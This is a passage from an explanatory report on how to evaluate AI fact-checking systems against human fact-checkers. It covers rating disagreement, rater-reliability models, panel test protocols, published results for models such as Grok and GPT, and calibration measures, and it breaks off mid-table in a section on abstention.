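All these methods take one rating from each person, even when that person thinks two would be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this can lead evaluators to choose the wrong AI system. They instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every rating that person considers reasonable.

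The 21% pay-raise claim shows how the problem arises. Suppose five fact-checkers all consider False defensible and four of them also accept Mostly False. Forced to choose, all five pick False. System A accepts both ratings but picks Mostly False when it has to choose, while system B accepts only False:

| | False | Mostly False | Matches the panel's single choice | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
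| Panel: share accepting the rating | 1.0 | 0.8 | | |
| System A | 1 | 1 | No | 0.04 |
| System B | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.64 |

An evaluator who collected only single ratings would choose system B, although system A matches the panel much more closely. The squared error for each rating is the square of the difference between the system's figure and the panel's, and the mean squared error is the average over all the ratings. This measure also penalises a system that accepts every rating. If nobody on the panel accepted the other four PolitiFact ratings, a system that accepted all six would have a total squared error of 4.04.

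Guerdan and colleagues judge a measure by how well the system chosen with it performs afterwards. One criterion is decision consistency, the share of items on which the system's ratings and the human raters' ratings would lead to the same action, such as removing a post. Another is the bias in an overall estimate, such as the share of posts that are toxic. In fact-checking, the equivalent tasks would be deciding whether to attach a warning to a post and estimating what share of a party's claims are false.

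The experiments covered nine commercial AI models and eleven rating tasks, according to daily.dev. Systems chosen with response sets performed up to 31% better, according to the summary site PaperNotes.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes a case study showing how large the loss can be and how hard it is to measure. Five AI models judged whether online comments were toxic. The model that best matched the most common human answer made the same decisions as the raters on 55% of the comments, while the best available model did so on 84%. Choosing a model by the usual measure therefore led to a result that was 34% worse in relative terms.

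But the dataset contained only single answers, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who did not call a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. The 34% loss is based on an assumed share of 30%. When they assumed a share of zero, the response-set measure did far worse than the usual one, selecting a model with 6% consistency when the best had 61%. Response sets help when forced choices hide a lot of uncertainty, and an evaluator has to ask raters to find out how much is hidden.

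The researchers also prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, nobody can reliably reconstruct response sets from single ratings unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. Published fact-checks therefore cannot replace asking a panel directly. For a true-or-false question, adding one option, such as "either is defensible", would make the form complete. In their simulations, one rating per item on a complete form was as useful for selecting a system as three on an incomplete one.

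### Inferring the truth from the pattern of agreement

A majority vote counts careful and careless fact-checkers equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates, without an answer key, how reliable each rater is. They assumed that every item has a hidden true label, that each rater has fixed error rates for each true label, and that raters make errors independently.

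An evaluator usually starts by treating the majority's verdicts as correct and estimating each fact-checker's error rates from them. The evaluator then recalculates the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to the fact-checkers who seem more reliable, and uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The evaluator repeats these two steps until the figures barely change.

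Reliability leaves a trace in the rates of agreement. In the simplest case, with two labels and equal error rates on true and false claims, fact-checkers with accuracies a and b agree on a share p of claims, where:

2p − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Three fact-checkers give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If each pair agrees 68% of the time, the solution is that all three are right 80% of the time, as in the original example. (The equations fit equally well if all three are right only 20% of the time, so the evaluator must also assume that they do better than chance.)

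The model can overrule a majority. Suppose one fact-checker is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and that half of all claims are true. If the first says "true" and the others say "false", the probability that the claim is true is:

(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.89

With more than two ratings, the model can also learn that one organisation uses False where others use Mostly False.

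The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose three fact-checkers rely on the same incorrect official figures for 20% of claims, so they all give the same wrong verdict on them. On the other 80%, they are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, as before. Their real accuracy is 64%, but each pair now agrees on 74% of claims, and the equations give an accuracy of 85%. The shared mistakes make the fact-checkers look more reliable. On each claim affected by the bad figures, the model assigns the wrong verdict a probability of more than 99%.

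If the shared errors fall equally on true and false claims, and half of all claims are true, the model fits the three fact-checkers' verdicts perfectly, so the evaluator could not detect the errors from the data. Adding more fact-checkers who used the same figures would further increase the model's confidence. A political bias shared by all the panel members, or a habit of starting from one another's articles, would have the same effect.

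Knowing how often the panel is wrong is not enough to correct an AI system's score. Resnick and colleagues give the example of human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect system would match 90% of them, but so would a system that was right only 80% of the time, if it repeated all the humans' errors and added as many of its own. Telling the two systems apart requires evidence from outside the panel about whether the system and the humans make the same mistakes.

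The Dawid–Skene model is also of little use when fact-checkers disagree about what a claim means, because there may be no single hidden label to recover. It is most useful when the claims are specific and factual and the fact-checkers have worked separately.

### A protocol for testing a system

A sound test needs six fact-checkers per claim, three to determine how contested the claim is and another three to provide the verdicts for scoring. The six can differ from claim to claim, but they should come from organisations with different methods and political reputations, since colleagues are likely to share sources and habits.

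The evaluator should record the AI system's answers first and keep them from the panel. Each member then researches the claims alone, without seeing the others' verdicts or any published fact-check. The instructions need to include this rule because fact-checkers normally consult one another's work. For each claim, members should record their preferred rating, every other rating they would accept, and how they interpreted the claim. Recording the interpretations lets the evaluator separate disputes about evidence from disputes about meaning.

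To compare results by level of consensus, the evaluator groups the claims by how closely three of the six panel members agree, for example unanimous, one step apart and further apart. The evaluator then scores the AI system against the other three members' ratings. Averaging over all 20 ways of dividing the panel keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary division.

Within each stratum, the human baseline is the scoring members' average agreement with one another, and the system's score is its average agreement with each of them. The evaluator should report both figures and their difference, and repeat the comparison using response sets. To check the procedure, the evaluator can put a held-out fact-checker in the system's place. If she also appears to beat the panel on contested claims, the procedure is producing the advantage.

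The difference also needs a confidence interval. The evaluator can draw claims at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat the process about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the system and six fact-checkers are each right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about six percentage points of agreement for 100 claims and three points for 400. Those margins correspond to about ten and five points of accuracy, respectively, so a test with 100 claims could easily miss a real difference between the system and a typical fact-checker. The margins will be wider within each stratum.

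Resampling claims does not show how much the result depends on which six fact-checkers took part. The evaluator should also publish the system's agreement with each fact-checker and repeat the analysis leaving out one of them at a time. If removing one person changes which side scores higher, the panel is too small to support a conclusion about fact-checkers in general.

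## How closely current AI systems match fact-checkers

Published tests of AI systems are much simpler than this protocol. Most compare a system with a single fact-checker, usually PolitiFact, on claims whose verdicts are already online. The best comparison with several fact-checkers comes from X, where Grok agreed with a hired fact-checker on 57.9% of posts and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. Chatbots still make mistakes that a professional would be unlikely to make, such as accepting AI-generated pictures of news events as real, so the similar agreement rates do not mean that Grok is about as good as a professional.

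### Fifteen older models on PolitiFact's scale

The largest test is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model saw the claim and the speaker's name, and chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

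The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model also finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the six ratings' F1 scores, so each rating counts equally and a model gains little by always giving the most common one.

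| Condition | Model | Macro F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always answering "False" | 0.08 | 31% |
| No search | GPT-4o | 0.26 | 27% |
| No search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 32% |
| Reasoning, no search | o1 | 0.38 | 42% |
| Web search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 29% |
| Web search | GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 77% |
| Curated database | GPT-4o | 0.90 | 86% |
| Curated database and web search | GPT-4o Search | 0.92 | 92% |

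Without search, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact rating less often than a program that always answered "False" would have. The six-step scale partly explains the low scores, since a model that rates a Pants on Fire claim False gets no credit. In earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% right when researchers merged PolitiFact's ratings into true and false.

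Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average than their standard versions, and one of Google's scored slightly lower. Web search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score but did not improve the scores of Google's models, which almost never cited a page.

The GPT search models cited fact-checkers most often, followed by news outlets and government websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, classifies nearly 99% of the cited sources as credible, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The citations leaned left, clustering around PolitiFact's score of −0.3 on a scale from −1 (only Democrats share the site) to +1 (only Republicans do). They still leaned left after the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

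That scale measures who shared a site's links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. A site can therefore score as left-leaning because Democrats often share it, even if its reporting is neutral. The result is a good reason to check the systems' verdicts for political bias, but it is weak evidence that the verdicts are biased.

### Looking up the verdict

For the curated condition, DeVerna and colleagues built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. They gave each model the summaries that most closely matched the claim, and macro F1 rose by 233% on average. They concluded that AI models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by their ability to reason about it.

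The experiment can't support that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. 98% of the time, when a model received six summaries, one of them described the article that had rated the claim. In those cases the model only had to recognise the claim and copy the rating, so the results are weak evidence that it could have judged the claim itself.

The researchers told GPT-3.5 each article's verdict and asked it to write a summary focused on the article's main conclusion, so deleting the verdict from the end of the summary would not have solved the problem. A better test would give the model being tested the budget tables and transcripts that PolitiFact's reporter used, but not the article.

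The web search results have the same weakness, to a lesser degree. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers and matched PolitiFact's exact rating 77% of the time. Snopes gives the same rating as PolitiFact on only about 70% of the claims both have checked, even when Pants on Fire counts as False. GPT-4o Search most likely agrees with PolitiFact more often than Snopes does because it drew on PolitiFact's articles.

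Verdict leakage of this kind predates chatbots. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) cites work from 2022 showing that the evidence in popular test datasets often came from the same fact-check that supplied the verdict. Lu and Setiawan also measured how much other pages published after the claim reveal about the verdict once fact-checkers' websites are removed.

Researchers worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, and compared a model's accuracy with and without pages published after the claim. Accuracy was 78.2% with only the pages they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. They attribute about half of the difference, 3.1 points, to hindsight. The rest arose because they could find no dated earlier page for many claims, which left the model with little to read. On a second dataset, where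 only 4% of the evidence was published after the claim, the difference was negligible.

A model may also have learned from its training data how a story turned out. To test this, Lu and Setiawan hid the names in 2,554 claims and asked the model Qwen3-14B to judge them without evidence. The share of true claims it correctly accepted fell from 42% with the names visible to 13% with them hidden. Overall accuracy barely changed, because most of the claims were false and the model now rejected nearly all of them.

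This is suggestive, but hiding names also removes information that an unbiased judge would need. One true claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so the claim became that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. The model had good reason to be less confident about that version.

DeVerna and colleagues may still be right that much of the difficulty lies in finding evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant than with search results. In one experiment, a leading commercial model was less accurate with search results than with no evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports a similar loss, of 17 to 29 points, when a system had to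 work from a full collection of documents instead of the annotators' selection. Both comparisons probably exaggerate what better search could achieve, because the evidence annotators select tends to point towards their verdict.

### Tests of newer models

Tests of models released since mid-2025 are smaller or cover narrower kinds of claims. *Althea* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people check claims. Its developers compared it with general-purpose systems on ten claims, three of which had conflicting evidence or mixed verdicts from fact-checkers. ChatGPT running GPT-5 was right on all ten, Google's AI Mode missed one, and Perplexity missed two. The GPT-5 result is encouraging, but a system that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about once in nine attempts. ChatGPT could also have found published fact-checks.

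A larger test is tucked into a study of how users behave after a correction, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026). The researchers needed an AI model to rate how misleading posts were, so they first tried GPT-5.4 mini on 2,159 claims with PolitiFact verdicts:

| PolitiFact's verdict | Claims | Average misleadingness score |
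|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.76 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.87 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 |

The model ranked the four groups in the right order, but it scored even the True claims as fairly misleading. The full-sized GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did only slightly better. One possible reason is that PolitiFact selects claims that sound wrong, so even the true ones in its archive are unusually suspicious. A model that scores true claims as misleading would do well on an archive of mostly false claims and much worse on the posts that people ask Grok about.

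NewsGuard tests the opposite risk, that chatbots will accept falsehoods. In January 2026 it tested 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on ten false claims in the news. According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), they repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. The company then worked with the American broadcaster NPR to test chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In August, Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

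The two tests used different claims, so the better result in August is not clear evidence that chatbots had improved. Both tests also focused on false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored very well.

### Grok, Perplexity and three hired fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study of fact-checking on X avoids some of these problems. It covers posts that users chose, many of which no fact-checker will ever examine, and compares the AI verdicts with those of several people. Its figures have changed as the authors revised it. The abstract of *@Grok Is This True?* from February 2026 reported that the two AI accounts were clearly worse than fact-checkers. In September the authors, joined by two colleagues, released a fifth version under the title *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren summarise its results in *Fact-check?*:

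| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by hired fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

The September figures are preferable because they come from a larger sample. But the gap between Grok and the fact-checkers narrowed mostly because the fact-checkers' agreement with one another fell by 4.7 points. Grok's agreement with them rose by 3.4 points.

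The two Grok figures may also reflect different ways of accessing Grok. The February figure is for the account that replies to people on X. In the same version, Grok did better when the researchers used xAI's interface for programmers (API), and its agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from their agreement with one another. The September figure is for "Grok-3", which could mean either. If the researchers queried the API later, Grok might also have found evidence that didn't exist when the X account replied.

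The remaining results come from the February version. Perplexity's account agreed with fact-checkers 57.7% of the time, slightly more than Grok's. The two accounts agreed with each other on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false. Established fact-checkers appear to contradict each other far less often, well under 1% of the time, though they mostly publish on claims that are clearly wrong.

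Perplexity's model agreed with Grok much more often in Wack and Warren's check, but that comparison excluded Grok's mixed verdicts and the cases Perplexity could not resolve. Of the 167 mixed cases it could resolve, Perplexity rated 100 accurate. Much of the disagreement between AI systems, like that between fact-checkers, is therefore about claims that fall between true and false.

Some of the measured disagreement may also come from how people classify the replies. Grok answers in prose, so someone has to decide which verdict a reply contains. Two people classified 100 replies for Wack and Warren as true, false, mixed or declined, and they agreed on 84. They agreed on 99% of the 72 replies that both thought gave a clear verdict of true or false.

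The accounts also disagreed with Community Notes, the volunteer corrections on X. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports, from the study's first version, that the accounts rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that volunteers had labeled misleading. Volunteers can label an accurate statement misleading because it lacks context, so not all of these are AI errors.

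The Grok and Perplexity accounts were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning users as inaccurate, as were professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people in earlier studies. As with PolitiFact's tallies by party, the totals alone can't show why. Users of both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts. Most people who asked Grok were Republicans, while most who asked Perplexity were Democrats.

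In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but this did not happen with Perplexity.

The experiment shows that the verdicts persuade people. That is good when the verdicts are right, but DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which inaccurate or badly justified fact-checks made people worse at judging headlines. X users often have little to check a verdict against. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of Grok's answers included a link or named a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence.

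### Asking before the fact-check appears

Full Fact ran the most direct test of how chatbots handle claims that have no published verdict yet. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several models often made the same mistake, so the 33 entries contain 60 wrong answers:

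| Model | Entries with an error before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact does not give the number of questions it asked, so these counts cannot be converted into error rates. If every model received the same questions, the counts suggest that Grok did worst.

Of the 33 entries, 27 were about pictures or video. Three of the five models accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences, and Grok accepted an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, answering his critics. Errors about text were rarer but sometimes more political. For example, Grok wrongly said that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

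OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to posts instead of the images themselves. The second objection matters because a model that cannot open an image can only guess what it shows. Even so, a model in that position would have done better to say that it could not see the image.

Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when Full Fact's articles were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before then.

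Published verdicts helped the models when Full Fact questioned them a second time. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's work when they corrected other answers. A test run only after publication would have missed these errors. Two Gemini models, however, still accepted a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

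Full Fact's new benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, studies a different problem, whether chatbots give reliable answers from one day to the next. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 1,540 answers from each. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

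The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive ones. Their most revealing errors were presenting old figures or policies as current and treating rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. They were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

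*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also found that repeating an identical request can produce a different verdict. An evaluator who asks each question only once therefore can't tell whether a correct answer was reliable or due to chance.

### What equal agreement establishes

The comparison on X is fair in one important respect, because it compares Grok with individual fact-checkers, just as it compares them with one another. This avoids the advantage a system gets from being compared with a pooled label. The fact-checkers' 59.3% agreement is close to the 63% for an average pair of freelancers in Allen and colleagues' experiment, so they do not seem to have been unusually inconsistent. On posts like these, Grok's verdict predicted a fact-checker's verdict about as well as another fact-checker's did. Grok's 42% rate of disagreement with fact-checkers is therefore not enough reason to dismiss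 it.

The sample is too small to show that Grok and the fact-checkers are equal. In the previous section's simple model, which assumes two labels and independent errors, the margin of error on the gap between them is about six points with 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok could therefore be anywhere from seven points behind the fact-checkers to four points ahead.

The uncertainty about accuracy is larger. In the same model, 59.3% agreement implies that each fact-checker is right about 72% of the time. Grok would be right about 68% of the time, but anything from roughly 55% to 82% would fit the results. The model assumes that errors are independent, which is probably untrue, so these figures only illustrate that a small gap in agreement is weak evidence of a difference in accuracy.

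The human standard is also lower than it sounds, because a hired fact-checker working alone doesn't have PolitiFact's editors. The less the human fact-checkers agree with each other, the easier it is for a system to match their agreement rate.

An AI system can agree with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other and still make serious errors on easy claims. Suppose that all fact-checkers would give the same verdict on 20 out of 100 claims, and would split three to one between two verdicts on each of the other 80. Two fact-checkers would agree on all 20 clear claims and, on average, 50 of the others, or 70% in total. An AI system that always gave the more popular verdict on the 80 split claims would match a typical fact-checker on 60 of them, so it could get 10 of the 20 clear claims wrong and still score 70%.

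Most of the errors on Full Fact's list involve questions that fact-checkers would rarely disagree about, such as whether a clip comes from a video game. They may argue about whether a politician's claim deserves a Half True rating. A user who trusted a chatbot because it agreed with fact-checkers as often as they agreed with one another would not expect these errors.

Comparing the system with a panel of three fact-checkers would hardly reveal the problem. In the example, the three would all agree on about 55 of the 100 claims. The faulty system would match them on 80% of those, compared with 83% for a fourth fact-checker. To find the ten bad answers, someone would have to read the system's mistakes one by one, as Full Fact's reporters did.

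## Making stated confidence match the evidence

Suppose an AI system rates a claim "mostly false" with 70% confidence. That could mean that the claim has a 70% chance of proving false, or that 70% of competent fact-checkers would choose that label. A hurried reader might even conclude that 70% of the claim is false. The first two figures are both useful, but they can be very different for the same claim, and an evaluator has to test them in different ways.

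Some displayed confidence figures are not the probability that the verdict is correct. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI fact-check that rated a claim about windmills False with 31% certainty. The system could only answer True or False, so anyone who read the 31% as a probability would have concluded that the claim was probably true. The researchers calculated the figure from the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model divided probability between possible answers.

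### Doubt about the facts and disagreement about the label

Members of Congress almost certainly did not give themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. But PolitiFact and Snopes chose different labels for that claim, so a system could reasonably estimate that only about 60% of fact-checkers would label it False. It could then report 99% confidence that the raise didn't happen and 60% confidence that a fact-checker would choose that label.

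On the day Snopes checked the rumour about DMX's vaccination, it was unclear what had happened, but most fact-checkers might have agreed that the right label was Unproven.

An evaluator can test the first kind of confidence only on claims that later evidence can settle. The evaluator can test the second kind by asking more fact-checkers to rate the claims and counting their ratings.

The share of fact-checkers who choose a label is also a poor estimate of the chance that they are right. Suppose again that each fact-checker is right 80% of the time on true-or-false claims, that their errors are independent, and that half of all claims are true. The odds that the majority is right are then:

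odds = (0.8 / 0.2) ^ (majority votes − minority votes)

When the vote is two to one, the majority has 67% of the votes but an 80% chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1). When the vote is six to four, the majority has only 60% of the votes but a 94% chance of being right (odds of 16 to 1).

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 39 collections of human labels. On average, the majority was right more often than its share of the votes would suggest. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's reliability, was instead overconfident. Singer and colleagues assume in their theory that raters' errors are independent, and leave open what happens when they are not, such as when fact-checkers share a faulty source.

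### Why the usual calibration measure fails

Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error, or ECE. They group a system's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

If a system gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

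The measure requires a right answer for every item, and when people disagree, researchers generally use the majority's. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the problem with this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The dataset's creators had chosen sentences that divided people. On one part of the dataset, an ideal predictor that reported the exact share of people who chose each label scored an ECE of 0.25, much worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14.

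The ideal predictor's top label always matched the majority's, so its accuracy under ECE was 100%. Its average confidence was only 75%, because on average 75% of people chose the most popular label. It therefore scored as underconfident, even though it described human disagreement exactly. To improve its score, it would have had to overstate how much people agreed.

Adjusting a system's confidence to fit the majority's labels can make it a worse match for the labels of individual raters. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of items and an ambiguous group on which raters split 70 to 30. They applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against the majority's labels but rose from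 6.3% to 9.6% against individual raters' labels, because the correction pushed the model towards certainty on items where 30% of raters disagreed with it.

Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the system's probabilities for each item with the share of human raters who chose each label. This works well with 100 raters, but panels of fact-checkers are small. If 60% of all fact-checkers would rate a claim False, three chosen at random would all rate it False 22% of the time, and the claim would look undisputed.

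Evaluators can make up for small panels by using many claims. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen rating per item corrected a model's confidence about as well as the full set of ratings did. Their tests used images and sentence pairs, but the result is encouraging for fact-checking, where each extra rating is expensive.

### Scoring the whole spread

The Brier score compares a system's probabilities with one fact-checker's rating at a time. For each possible label, the evaluator takes the system's probability, subtracts 1 if the fact-checker chose that label or 0 if not, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

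Suppose that 60% of a panel rate a claim False, 30% Mostly False and 10% Half True. One system is certain that the label is False, and another reports the panel's exact spread:

| Fact-checker's rating | Share of panel | Score if certain of False | Score if reporting the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 60% | 0 | 0.26 |
| Mostly False | 30% | 2 | 0.86 |
| Half True | 10% | 2 | 1.26 |
| Expected score | | 0.80 | 0.54 |

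For example, when a fact-checker says False, the second system scores (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Weighting each column by the panel's shares gives the expected scores in the last row.

The expected score has two parts:

expected score = (1 − Σ p²) + Σ (q − p)²

Here p is the panel's share for each label and q is the system's probability. The first part, 0.54, comes from disagreement among the fact-checkers, and no system can reduce it. The second part is the system's error, which is 0 for the system that reports the spread and 0.26 for the one that is certain. A system can therefore get the best expected score only by reporting the spread it expects.

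Pooling the ratings into the single label False before scoring would reverse the result. The certain system would score a perfect 0, and the other would score 0.26.

The Brier score ignores the order of the labels. If a system moved the 30% from Mostly False to True, it would score 0.72, the same as if it had moved the 30% to Pants on Fire. An evaluator who wants larger misses to count for more can use the ranked probability score, which applies the same method to running totals of the probabilities along the scale.

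A more serious limit is that a system scores well by copying the panel's mistakes. Suppose that the claim is in fact True and that the whole panel relied on an incorrect official figure. A third system finds the corrected figure and gives True a probability of 90% and Half True 10%:

| System's answer | Score against the panel | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of False | 0.80 | 2.00 |
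| The panel's spread | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 90% True, 10% Half True | 1.80 | 0.02 |

The only system that got the facts right scored by far the worst against the panel. Evaluators should therefore ask for two separate numbers: the probability that the factual statement is true and the expected spread of ratings. They should test the probability against later evidence wherever they can.

How a system arrives at its probabilities also matters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied AI models that graded chatbot replies. Averaging a model's whole distribution of grades gave better results than using its single most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. Asking the model to reason first made the distribution narrower. In one test with GPT-4o, now an old model, the standard deviation fell from 10% of the scale's length to 4%. After reasoning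 to one conclusion, a model may show little sign of how easily it could have reached another. Running the whole process several times would reveal some of that uncertainty.

### Five confident models

Current models rarely express much doubt about political or other claims. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, which uses data from July 2026, compared five leading models with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, and its users had submitted the 1,000 claims since the beginning of May. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts from True to False and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. All five gave usable answers on 997 claims:

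| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims on which the models were not unanimous | 63% |
| Claims with verdicts two or more categories apart | 23% |
| Claims that one model called True and another False | 3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha for verdicts | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for confidence | 0.44 |
| Answers with a confidence of 9 or 10 | 76% |

The results for the 173 political claims were similar. The models disagreed on 66% of them, and their verdicts were two or more categories apart on 25%. One of these claims was that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran. Two models called it True, two Mostly False and one False, although the Senate publishes its votes.

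Five raters are seldom unanimous, so the 63% figure is less bad than it sounds. On average across the ten pairs of models, both gave the same verdict on 63% of claims (the matching figures are a coincidence). Pairs of professional fact-checkers gave identical ratings at about the same rate in the studies described earlier, though on different claims and scales. Like the professionals, the models disagreed mostly about the middle of the scale. When most models chose True or False, all five agreed about half the time, compared with about one time in ten or less for the three verdicts in between.

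The high confidence is harder to defend. If each claim has one right label, at least 1,130 of the 4,985 answers were wrong, because that many differed from the most common verdict on their claim. The models were therefore right at most 77% of the time, but their average confidence was 9.0 out of 10. This is good evidence of overconfidence if a 9 means roughly 90%, but Lenz defined 10 as "fully certain" without tying the lower numbers to probabilities. Some claims might also not have one right label, since a model could be sure of the facts while two neighbouring labels were equally defensible.

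The models also used the confidence scale differently. Gemini gave 69% of its answers a 10, while Claude gave 18% of its answers a 10. A 9 from each may therefore not indicate the same level of confidence.

Confidence was still informative when Lenz compared all five models. On the 451 claims where every model's confidence was at least 9, their verdicts were two or more categories apart only 3% of the time. On the 149 claims where at least one model's confidence was 6 or lower, they were that far apart 54% of the time. Someone who asks a single model cannot see whether the others are less confident, but a service that consults several could warn them.

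Lenz had no answer key, so its study measures consistency and cannot show which model was most accurate. Lenz also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people should not rely on a single chatbot, although it published its data and code. It asked each model about each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation within a model. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied roughly 140 of the answers recorded as Claude Fable 5's, because Fable 5 had returned nothing usable in those cases.

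Lenz did not allow the models to abstain. Its reasons were that some models refused much more readily than others, which would have made them hard to compare, and that a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a claim checked. The first reason is sound, but the second is less convincing. For example, one claim was that no lossless copy of a certain album exists, and the models' verdicts ranged from True to False. A web search that finds no copy is weak evidence that none exists, and telling a user this would have been more helpful than giving any of the five verdicts.

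### When declining to answer is useful

By abstaining, a system can make fewer mistakes on the claims it does answer, at the cost of answering fewer. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats fact-checking as this kind of trade-off. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 80 clear claims and 50% of 20 unclear ones:

| Policy | Claims answered | Share of answers right |
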